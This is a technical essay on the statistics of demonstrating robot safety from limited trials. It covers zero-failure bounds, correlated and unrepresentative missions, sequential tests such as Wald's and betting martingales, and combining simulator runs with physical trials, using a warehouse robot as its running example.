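### A good robot can fail the test

The bound protects the owner against accepting a dangerous robot. The makers worry that a robot that meets the requirement may still strike someone during the test and be rejected. Quality engineers call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

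For a zero-failure test just long enough to establish a limit *L*, a robot with true failure rate *p* passes with probability

0.05^(*p*/*L*)

Suppose the simulator is right and the robot strikes someone once per million missions, a tenth of the limit. It has a 74% chance of completing 300,000 missions without striking anyone, and so of passing. A robot that strikes someone five times per million missions also meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a robot would need a rate of about one strike per 5.8 million missions, 58 times lower than the limit.

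A longer test that allows a failure or two is kinder to good robots and no easier on bad ones.

| True strike rate | No strikes in 300,000 | At most one in 474,000 | At most two in 630,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 5 per million | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 10 per million (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The extra missions help a lot if the robot is ten times better than required. If it is only twice as good, it fails even the longest of these tests more than half the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 1.94 million missions, with up to 12 strikes allowed, and that test should not be run among real workers.

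Makers who expect to pass a short test therefore need a robot with a large safety margin, and a reason to believe it has one before the test begins. The 10 simulated strikes might be such a reason, but only if the simulator misses few real strikes.

### What robotics researchers do in practice

Most researchers who train robots aren't trying to certify them, and their samples are very small by these standards. More recent per-task counts are even lower than the 20 to 40 physical trials that Badithela and colleagues reported. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, using a language model to help read them. Of the 89 papers with physical experiments, 19 omit the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15.

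Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found a similar pattern in 13 papers on policies that follow written instructions. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company and was proposing a replacement for the usual methods, but the two surveys agree well.

*NoTVLA* (2025) used 20 physical trials per task, omitted uncertainty intervals "to keep the reporting compact", and described the results as sanity checks. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran 30 and reported the intervals. Its robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, which gives an interval of 66% to 93% for the success rate.

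Even a perfect score over 10 to 40 trials is weak evidence of reliability. If all 10 trials succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. The bound falls to 14% for 20 successes in 20 trials and 7% for 40 in 40.

Moderate success rates are no easier to measure. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty after 10 trials at about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks. With 100 trials, the uncertainty falls to about ±10 points. Reaching ±5 takes about 380 trials by Arkhangelskiy's calculation, because halving the error requires roughly four times as many.

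Comparing two policies can take even more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. In the pancake experiment, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17, a gap of almost 19 percentage points. Starting from a uniform prior, Kress-Gazit and colleagues still estimated an 11% probability that B was the better policy. Abuelsamen quotes a team at the Toyota Research Institute as warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

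Researchers can still learn a lot from a few trials about how a policy fails and what to fix. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies put an energy bar on a tray, one succeeded 13 times out of 20 and the other 14, which is no evidence that either is better. But when the first policy failed, it had usually failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second picked up the bar every time but sometimes failed to put it on the tray.

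Researchers have also found ways to learn more from each trial. Arkhangelskiy compared how long policies took to succeed, instead of only whether they did, and could then tell apart two pairs of similar policies with 25 to 30 runs per object. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with early stopping and reports up to 70% fewer trials than a batch of fixed size. Both methods are good for choosing between policies, but they help the warehouse owner much less. The owner needs the absolute rate of one rare event, a strike, which has no graded score unless near misses can stand in for it.

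Rejecting a robot can also take far fewer trials than approving one. If the warehouse robot had hit someone once in its 300 missions, the 95% lower bound on its strike rate would have been about one in 5,800, or 17 times the owner's limit. A robot that met the limit would have had at most a 0.3% chance of hitting anyone in that many missions. That one strike would therefore have been enough to reject the robot after 300 missions, while approving it takes a thousand times as many.

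## Which physical trials count as independent and representative?

Even 300,000 missions without a strike would satisfy the warehouse owner only if four assumptions hold: the testers draw each mission from the operating distribution, the outcome of one mission doesn't change the odds for another, the robot stays the same during and after the test, and someone notices every strike.

In a single laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the 25 runs of each policy were far from 25 independent trials. After the lab was reorganized, the team ran one of the policies eight more times from four of the same arrangements. It failed all eight, although it had succeeded in 13 of its 20 earlier runs from those arrangements.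 At the old success rate, the chance of eight failures is about 1 in 4,400. The policy was unchanged, but something in its surroundings was different.

Their observers also disagreed about what counted as a failure. A robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure, and the third called it a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria beforehand and having them applied by someone who didn't write them.

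Missed failures weaken the bound. A worker whose sleeve the robot brushed, for example, might well not report it. If testers notice only a fraction *d* of strikes, *n* missions with no noticed strikes bound the rate of noticed strikes at 3/*n* and the rate of all strikes at 3/(*dn*). For the 300 warehouse missions, noticing only half the strikes raises the bound from 1% to 2%.

### Thirty missions a day for ten days

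Suppose the makers ran their 300 missions on 10 days, 30 a day. Missions on one day share the same floor, lighting and staff, so their outcomes are probably correlated. Let *m* be the number of missions per day, σ² the variance of one mission's failure indicator, and ρ the correlation between two missions on the same day. The number of failures in a day then has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

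Independent missions would give only the first term. The ratio of the full variance to that term is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 missions are equivalent to about 77 independent ones (300/3.9), and the zero-failure bound rises from 1% to about 3.8%.

For rare failures, even a correlation of 0.1 between missions on the same day means that if one ends in a strike, any other mission that day has roughly a 10% chance of a strike. Spreading the same 300 missions over more days recovers most of the effective sample size lost to this correlation.

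| Schedule | Design effect | Effective number of missions | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, 30 missions a day | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 days, 10 missions a day | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 100 days, 3 missions a day | 1.2 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 days, 1 mission a day | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |

Adding missions to the same 10 days helps very little. At this correlation, 10 days provide no more information than 100 independent missions, however many missions the makers run.

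These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a test with no failures. If daily failure rates follow a beta distribution (the beta-binomial model), a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 2.2% for the 10-day schedule. If the robot instead has a 13% failure rate on about a quarter of days and never fails on the others, the correlation is the same but the bound is about 3.4%. The makers cannot estimate ρ from their own test, since 300 identical outcomes have no variance. They would have to estimate it from a more common event, such as emergency stops, and assume that strikes cluster in the same way.

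For the shirt-folding policy that later failed all eight runs, the correlation between runs from the same arrangement is roughly 0.6 to 0.75 by a standard estimate. Its 25 runs therefore provide about as much information as six to eight independent runs, although the estimate is very rough because it comes from only five arrangements.

In the worst case, failures depend only on a condition that lasts all day, such as a freshly polished floor on which the robot cannot brake. The 30 missions on a given day then amount to one observation, and 10 days without a strike can only bound the share of days with a strike at 26%. Every mission with a strike falls on such a day, so 26% also bounds the strike rate per mission, however the missions within a day depend on each other. This assumes that the days are independent, which is doubtful for 10 consecutive days in January with the same robot.

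*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has the same problem because the scene isn't reset between jobs, so each job starts from whatever state the earlier ones left. The paper therefore recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are few runs, as there are with only 10 days.

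### When the test differs from the job

Independent missions can still be the wrong missions. Suppose scenario *x* occurs with probability *T*(*x*) in the test and *U*(*x*) in actual use, and the robot fails in it with probability *g*(*x*). The difference between the two failure rates is

*p*(use) − *p*(test) = Σ *g*(*x*)[*U*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)]

Since *g*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the robot always fails in scenarios that are more common in use than in the test, and never fails in the others. It then equals the sum of *U*(*x*) − *T*(*x*) over the scenarios that the test underrepresents. This quantity is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, and it is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scenarios. Hence

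*p*(use) ≤ *p*(test) + total variation distance

If the makers tested only by day but 10% of real missions happen at night, the distance between test and real missions is at least 10%. After 300 test missions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore at least 11%.

Even if the makers knew that *p*(test) was zero, this argument would satisfy the owner only if the distance was at most one in 100,000. A single scenario missing from the tests could break the requirement. For example, a worker might kneel behind a pallet in two of every 100,000 missions, and the robot might hit the worker every time.

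Checking that the distance is small enough also takes a lot of data. Suppose observers watched 300,000 ordinary trips through the warehouse and saw only kinds that the testers had covered. By the rule of three, uncovered kinds could still make up one in 100,000 trips, which is the owner's whole limit. Watching trips is much cheaper than testing a robot, and it endangers nobody. But the observers would have to know which details matter to the robot, and few people would have listed a tidier laboratory as a new kind of scenario.

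The inequality covers the worst case. The makers could use a tighter bound if they knew that the robot's failure probability was at most *G* in every scenario, because the shift would then add at most *G* times the distance to the overall failure probability. With *G* = 1%, the distance could be as large as one in 1,000. But to justify that *G*, they would need evidence about the scenarios they had not tested.

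Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails the next day. A tester who treated those hours as independent would report a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of one in about 11,700 hours, even though the test included no leap day. If the program fails throughout 29 February, its real failure rate over the four-year cycle is one hour in 1,461, eight times the bound.

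### After a change to the robot

Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim applies only to the tested software version running on the tested hardware. Any change to either restarts the trial count, unless the makers can show why the old results still apply.

Which version of the robot was tested matters most after a failure. Suppose the robot hits someone on mission 180 of 300, the engineers fix the fault, and the remaining 120 missions are clean. Even if the makers know of no remaining fault, they can count only those 120 missions for the repaired robot, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% on its failure rate. Retraining a learned controller is a bigger change than most repairs because it can alter the robot's behaviour in scenarios unrelated to the reason for retraining. A new camera mount or different tyres can also make earlier trials unrepresentative.

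To keep the old evidence, the makers need an argument that the new robot is no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several arguments of this kind, for replaced systems and for systems moved to a new environment. Their basic logic is simple. For any limit *b*,

P(new rate ≤ *b*) ≥ P(old rate ≤ *b*) + P(new rate ≤ old rate) − 1

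If an assessor is 95% sure that the old robot met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the assessor should be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. These are degrees of belief, so the 95% has to come from a prior as well as the test. The 90% is usually harder to defend than the 95%.

After a small software change, the makers could replay the recorded sensor data from the 300 missions through the new version. If the new version issues the same commands at the same times throughout a mission, that mission would have gone the same way, so it counts as a trial of the new version too. Once the commands differ, the recording no longer shows what the robot would have sensed next, and the makers should count the mission as a possible failure. With two such missions in 300, the bound is about 2.1%. A retrained neural network would probably issue different commands in nearly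 all the missions.

### The argument over correlated tests

Some engineers think that statistics of this kind do not apply to software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, while the aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on reliability models because its drafters did not trust the results. Daniels and Tudor, replying to Ladkin and Littlewood, agree with the aviation standard. They point out that a program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, so its failure probability is not constant. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program that has failed will always fail again in exactly the same circumstances, but they treat failures as random because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise.

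The counter and leap-day examples are good arguments against testing one freshly started system over a single stretch of time, but weaker ones against random sampling. If testers sampled missions from the robots' whole working lives, including missions by robots that had been running for months, they would sometimes find the counter near its limit. Sampling a leap day is much less practical.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether tests are independent. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence consistent with the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state. In their model, each test fails with probability *p*, and a failure follows a failure with probability λ. The chance of *n* clean tests is

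(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = *p*, the tests are independent and the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of no failures is 1 − *p* for any number of tests. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a billion tests without a failure.

In one example, the assessors give a 5% probability to positively correlated tests. As tests without failures accumulate, their conservative confidence in a failure-rate limit of one in 10,000 rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. A system with a small failure rate should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so that explanation becomes less plausible as the clean record grows, but perfectly correlated tests remain a plausible explanation. Such correlation could arise because the tests are all too easy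 or because the testers' method of detecting failures doesn't work.

A few failures during the test can therefore help, because they rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more successful tests. Confidence also does not collapse if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults. For example, an assessor who assigns a 70% probability to the system having no faults and 5% to positive correlation ends up about 93% confident.

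In Salako and Zhao's calculations, a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the 99% bound. After 100,000 failure-free tests of a system that cannot be perfect, the bound is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain the tests are independent. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Nearly all of this increase comes from the possibility of perfect correlation. For rare failures, the formula above is close to *e*^(−*n*(1 − λ)*p*), so a fixed λ reduces the effective number of tests to *n*(1 − λ). Even λ = 0.5 only doubles the bound. Most people who doubt independence are thinking of moderate correlation, not of 300 missions that amount to one mission repeated. The assessor still needs evidence against perfect correlation from something other than a long clean record. Salako and Zhao note that their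 model cannot represent correlations that vary over time, such as those caused by seasonal weather. The model also links each test only to the one before, so it does not describe 30 missions that share a day.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the warning that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. They base it on the same two papers, so it is not independent confirmation.

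### Choosing and counting the missions

Choosing scenarios at random from records of real work is the best protection against an unrepresentative test, because testers otherwise tend to pick missions that are easy to set up. The makers can also fix the share of each important kind of scenario in advance, for example by running 30 of the 300 missions at night if 10% of the work happens at night. The trials are then no longer strictly independent, but according to *Beyond Binary Success* the effect is negligible as long as there are few kinds of scenario and many trials of each.

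Random selection does not help with conditions that last all day, so the makers should also spread the missions over days, sites and individual robots, and can then analyse the results in blocks, one for each day at each site. Researchers who compare policies often run their trials close together instead. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran all the competing versions from each starting condition in random order, without telling the operator which was which, so changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention affected all versions about equally. *Mulligan* (2026) keeps each comparison within one session, because the policy that scored 13 out of 20 later failed eight times in a row. Using a single session makes the comparison fairer, but it is a poor way to estimate an absolute failure rate, since every run shares that day's conditions.

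The makers should count near-identical missions as one trial, using a rule they write down before they start. They might group all missions in the same aisle, on the same shift and with the same type of load, and record a strike for the group if any of its missions had one. If 300 clean missions form 60 such groups, the bound is 4.9%, provided the groups are independent. More missions within those groups would not lower the bound, but clean missions on new days or at new sites would.

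## Can a tester stop early or continue without spoiling the bound?

Every bound so far assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, testers watch the results come in. If the first thousand trials have no failures, they want to stop and save money. If the robot fails once near the end, they want to run a few more trials to see whether the bound improves again.

### How repeated checking raises the error rate

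Suppose a tester must show that a robot's failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, so the robot should not pass. The tester computes the ordinary 95% bound after every trial and stops as soon as it drops below the limit. The tester stops at trial 2,995 if there have been no failures, at trial 4,742 if there has been one, and at trial 6,294 if there have been two.

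The chance of 2,995 clean trials is 5%, as intended. But the tester also approves the robot if those trials contain exactly one failure (a 15.0% chance) and the next 1,747 are clean (a 17.4% chance). This adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of 7.6%. Allowing a second failure and continuing to 6,294 trials raises the total to 9.4%, and allowing a third, with a stop at about trial 7,750, raises it to 10.8%. Each of these tests has a 5% error rate on its own, but the robot needs to pass only one of them, and a tester who keeps extending the trials indefinitely will eventually approve it.

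Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, showed the same problem for comparisons between two policies. They applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, after every pair of simulated outcomes. The test indicated a winner between equally good policies more often than the stated 5% of the time.

A crude remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. A tester who wants two checks could give each 2.5% and approve the robot after no failures in 3,688 trials or at most one in about 5,570. This works, but the tester still has to choose the number of checks beforehand.

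### Wald's test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a test that allows a decision after every trial. For the one-in-1,000 limit, the test works as follows.

1. Choose an unacceptable failure rate and a clearly good one, here 0.001 and 0.0001.
2. Start a running score at 1. After each trial, multiply it by the probability of the outcome at the good rate, divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate. A clean trial multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. A failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.
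3. Approve the robot if the score reaches 20, reject it if the score falls to 1/20, and otherwise run another trial.

The score is a *likelihood ratio*, and the procedure is the *sequential probability ratio test*. Any series of outcomes that takes the score to 20 is at least 20 times as probable for a robot with the good rate as for one with the unacceptable rate. This holds for every such series, so the chance of approving the unacceptable robot is at most a twentieth of the chance of approving the good one, and therefore at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on when each series ends, so the tester can check after every trial. The same reasoning in reverse limits the chance of rejecting the good robot to 5%.

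(Wald's own thresholds are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α and β are the two permitted error rates. For 5% each they come to 19 and 1/19, which is an approximation. The thresholds of 20 and 1/20 are slightly more cautious.)

With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, 332 more than the fixed test needs. One failure cuts the score to a tenth of its value, and recovering takes about 2,560 more trials without a failure. Two failures within roughly the first 1,790 trials end the test with a rejection.

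A fair comparison for Wald's test is the fixed test that allows two failures in 6,294 trials, because the two have similar risks. The fixed test approves the unacceptable robot 5% of the time and rejects the good one 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% and 2.3% for Wald's test. The fixed test can also end early, at the third failure.

| True failure rate | Wald's test, average trials | Fixed test, average trials |
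|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4,250 | about 6,250 |
| 4 in 10,000 | about 5,500 | about 5,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,500 | about 2,900 |
| 1 in 100 | about 200 | about 300 |

Wald's test saves the most trials when the robot is clearly good or clearly bad, and it needs slightly more trials than the fixed test when the robot is in between. According to Snyder and colleagues, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average if the true success rate is one of the two chosen rates.

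An individual test can run much longer than the average, and Wald's procedure sets no maximum. Standards bodies therefore publish versions with a cut-off. *Reliability testing* (2019), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has tables of plans for pass-or-fail trials that keep the maximum low without adding much to the average. The plans assume independent trials with a constant failure probability. The standard offers guidance on extrapolating to failure ratios below 0.001, and the warehouse owner's limit is a hundred times lower than that. A companion standard, IEC (2023), covers failures per hour.

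The US defence department's handbook of reliability tests, *MIL-HDBK-781A*, is for guidance only. Schmieder (2012), speaking at a defence testing conference, wanted to revive its approach and expected savings where reliability is well above or below the requirement. The table above supports that expectation.

All of these plans are difficult to use for safety. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that testers of such software usually have to find and remove the fault behind any failure, and a repair can restart the trial count. The figure of 2,560 extra trials therefore applies to a failure that nobody repairs, which is realistic for a dropped box but not for a collision with a person.

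### Betting against a failure rate

There is another way to read the running score, as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the robot fails once in 1,000 trials. If the claim is true, a trial is clean with probability 0.999 and the gambler's expected money after one trial is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

If the claim is true, the bet is fair and the gambler breaks even on average. If the robot is safer than claimed, clean trials are more common than the odds imply and the gambler tends to get richer, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

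Statisticians call such a fortune a *test martingale*. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected next value equal to its current value if the claim is true. An *e-value* is any nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, so the gambler's money at any chosen moment is one. *Ville's inequality* limits how often the gambler gets rich by luck:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

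To see why, let the gambler stop on reaching 20 dollars. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected final amount would exceed 1 dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. The result is useful to testers because it bounds the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter when they stop. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that such measures of evidence remain valid when people stop or continue "for any reason", including an exhausted budget.

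The gambler can place bolder or more cautious bets by choosing a different good rate in Wald's formula.

| Failure rate the gambler bets on | Clean trials needed | Extra clean trials per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | no recovery |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,025 | about 4,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | about 2,560 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | about 1,390 |

Betting on a failure rate of exactly zero needs no more clean trials than the fixed test. But a failure has probability zero under that bet, so the gambler loses all the money after a single one, and no number of later clean trials can win it back. The gambler can hedge by putting 50 cents on zero and 50 cents on one in 10,000. About 3,140 clean trials then suffice, and after one failure the money on one in 10,000 can still grow.

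### From a test to a bound

To get a bound on the failure rate, the tester bets against every possible rate at once. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, worked this out for any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task that a robot completes. For each candidate average *m*, a separate gambler starts with one dollar and after *t* trials has

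*K*ₜ(*m*) = Πᵢ₌₁ᵗ [1 + λᵢ(*X*ᵢ − *m*)]

Here *X*ᵢ is the score on trial *i*, and λᵢ is the bet, which the gambler must choose before that trial but may base on all the earlier ones. A positive λᵢ pays if scores tend to lie above *m*, and a negative one pays if they tend to lie below. Keeping λᵢ between −1/(1 − *m*) and 1/*m* ensures that the gambler never goes into debt. If the true average is *m*, each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the bet.

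After each trial, the tester keeps every *m* whose gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this set ever excludes the true average is at most 5%. The resulting series of intervals is called a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of error to 5% only at one sample size chosen in advance.

Wald's test is a special case. When *X* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean trial, and *m* is 0.001, a constant bet of λ = −0.9009 gives his factors of 1.0009 for a clean trial and 0.1 for a failure. The largest negative bet allowed, −1.001, amounts to betting that the failure rate is zero.

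For the 300 clean warehouse missions, the all-or-nothing bet gives the ordinary zero-failure bound of 1%. If the makers committed to that bet from the start, the bound stays valid whether they stop or continue, but they could never lower it after a strike. If they instead stake half on zero failures and the rest on more cautious bets, the first half alone gives a bound of 1.2%, and they can still lower the bound after a strike.

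As a safe default for general use, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping a gambler's loss on one trial at half or three quarters of the money. This default needs some care when failures are rare, because with the three-quarters cap, ruling out a failure rate of 0.001 takes at least 3,992 clean trials instead of 2,995.

The method requires only that each trial have the same expected score given everything that came before, which is a weaker condition than independence. The polished warehouse floor still fails it, because a clean morning there makes a strike in the afternoon less likely. A gambler could get rich by betting on clean afternoons, even if the robot's overall strike rate was too high.

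Mahboob and colleagues, whose notation for failures appeared earlier, also use bets to weight the results in a sim-to-real estimate.

### Comparing two policies

Robotics researchers mostly use sequential tests to decide which of two policies is better. Snyder and colleagues designed one called STEP for comparisons with few trials, where each trial either succeeds or fails. The tester chooses a permitted error rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. Before testing begins, a computer works out whether the tester should stop at each possible pair of success counts. It makes the stopping region as large as it can while allotting an equal share of the permitted error to each additional pair of trials.

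In one comparison using previously recorded robot trials, a policy folded a red towel in 56% of 50 trials, and a version with more training did so in 92% of 50. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 would have delayed the decision only to trial 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the difference is large. However, the 50 towel trials consisted of five starting positions repeated ten times each, so a test that stops after 19 trials covers the positions evenly only if the tester mixes their order.

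Sequential testing saved no trials when two policies performed similarly. The policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, and neither STEP nor the two competing sequential methods reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true success rates, the tester would need to allow for up to about 500 trials per policy.

The simulated experiments compared two policies on three tasks, with up to 500 trials of each policy per task. STEP needed 36 trials for the easiest comparison, 131 for the next, and 225 for a block-stacking task on which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. Its total of 392 trials was up to 32% lower than the competing methods' totals. One competing method, a betting method that needs no maximum number of trials, used fewer trials than STEP on the easiest comparisons. It used more on the hard ones because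 it has to guard against errors over an unlimited number of trials.

*Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential comparison to graded scores. Its gambler bets that the new policy is better. After each pair of trials, the money is multiplied by

1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1. If the new policy completes 80% of a task, the old one completes 50%, and ξ is 0.5, the money grows by 15%. With success or failure alone, the same pair of trials might count as two failures and leave it unchanged.

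The reported saving of up to 70% comes from simulation, where the method needed 598 runs instead of 2,000. On physical robots, it needed 286 instead of 500, a saving of 43%. The older method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed slightly fewer runs, 260, with the same graded scores, while STEP needed 376 with success-or-failure results.

On an apple-cutting task, graded scores separated the policies after 29 trials each, while no method could separate them by success rate in 50. Graded scores measure something slightly different, though, since a policy can get further on average and still finish the task less often. The paper's main theorem also states the guarantee backwards. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the test will favour a new policy that is no better, but the theorem presents this as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better once the test has favoured it.

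### Rare failures still take about 3/*p* trials

If a new policy always succeeded where the old one failed, a gambler making the largest bet would double the money with each pair of trials and pass 20 dollars after five pairs. Money bet against a failure rate of 0.001 can't grow that fast, because a successful trial is very likely even at that rate and so pays at most 0.1%.

The rule of three applies whatever the stopping rule. If a test can approve a robot after *n* clean trials, *n* must be at least about 3/*L*, where *L* is the limit on the failure rate. Allowing extra chances to pass after a failure doesn't reduce this minimum, because it can only raise the test's error rate.

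For the warehouse owner's limit of one strike in 100,000 missions, even the boldest bet turns one dollar into only 1.003 dollars after 300 clean missions. If the true rate matches the simulator's estimate of one in a million, Wald's test would take about 425,000 missions on average, compared with about 625,000 for the fixed test that allows two strikes. Even the shorter test would keep a single robot busy for eight years.

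As with a fixed test, a single early strike is enough to reject the robot, but the tester no longer has to choose the number of missions in advance. A second gambler could bet that the robot strikes someone once in 1,000 missions, against the claim that it meets the owner's limit. Each clean mission would cost this gambler about 0.1% of the money, while a strike would multiply the money by 100. A single strike within about the first 1,600 missions would take the total past 20 dollars.

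## How can many simulator runs and a few physical trials be combined into one estimate?

Stopping early saves some physical missions, but it doesn't use the 10 million missions the warehouse makers have already simulated. Simulated missions can replace some physical ones if the makers measure the simulator's error on paired trials and correct for it.

Take a common failure, such as dropping a box. Suppose the makers run 100 paired missions. The physical robot drops its box in 20 of them and the simulated robot in 12, with 10 missions in both counts. The makers then simulate 10,000 more missions, and the simulated robot drops its box in 10% of those. With *n* paired missions and *k* extra simulated ones, the combined estimate is

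*p̂* = (average of *S* over the *k* extra missions) + (average of *Y* − *S* over the *n* paired missions)

In this example, the combined estimate is 10% + (20% − 12%) = 18%. The first average estimates *q* and the second estimates *p* − *q*, so their sum is an unbiased estimate of *p*, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. This requires that the extra missions come from the same operating distribution as the paired ones and that nobody tuned the simulator on the paired trials.

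The estimate is lower than the 20% drop rate in the physical trials because the 100 paired missions were probably harder than usual. The simulated robot dropped a box in 12% of them, compared with 10% in the much larger sample, so the estimator lowers the physical rate by 2 points.

### One estimator with three names

If simulated failures had little to do with real ones, this adjustment would mostly add noise. A tester can shrink it with a weight β:

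*p̂* = *Ȳ* − β(*S̄*ₙ − *S̄*ₖ)

*Ȳ* is the physical failure rate, *S̄*ₙ the simulated rate in the paired missions, and *S̄*ₖ the simulated rate in the extra ones. Setting β to 0 gives the plain physical average, and setting it to 1 gives the estimate above. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

(1/*n*)[Var(*Y*) − 2β Cov(*Y*, *S*) + β² Var(*S*)] + (1/*k*)β² Var(*S*)

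where Cov is the covariance, the unscaled version of correlation. This is a quadratic in β, with its minimum at

β = [*k*/(*k* + *n*)] × Cov(*Y*, *S*)/Var(*S*)

Substituting that weight gives

Var(*p̂*) = (1/*n*) × [1 − (*k*/(*k* + *n*))ρ²] × Var(*Y*)

where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *S* across individual trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove this for robot testing. In the example, ρ is 0.58 and the best weight is 0.71. The estimate becomes 18.6%, and its standard error falls from 4.0 points to 3.3, which would otherwise take about 150 physical missions.

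Three research fields use versions of this estimator. Simulation specialists call *S* a *control variate*, an easily computed quantity correlated with the one that is hard to measure. The classical method assumes that the tester knows the mean of *S* exactly, and 10 million runs estimate it almost exactly. In *multifidelity Monte Carlo*, engineers use a fast, crude model to correct the estimate from a slow, detailed one. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, corrects the predictions of a machine-learning model. In one application, astronomers label a few galaxy images by hand and a vision model labels the rest. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026), two-model multifidelity Monte Carlo and prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight are algebraically the same estimator.

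| Version | Weight β |
|---|---|
| Plain physical average | 0 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 |
| Prediction-powered inference with all simulated trials pooled | *k*/(*k* + *n*) |
| Control variates, two-level multifidelity Monte Carlo, tuned prediction-powered inference | the best weight above |

The multifidelity literature also covers how to divide a budget between the two kinds of run. By Iyanda and Arief's formula, if a physical mission costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated one and ρ is 0.7, the makers should simulate about 31 missions for each physical one. They have simulated more than 30,000 for each, so the variance depends almost entirely on ρ, and further simulation would barely reduce it.

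| Correlation ρ | Variance removed | Physical missions that 300 paired ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 330 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 400 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 590 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,580 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 15,100 |

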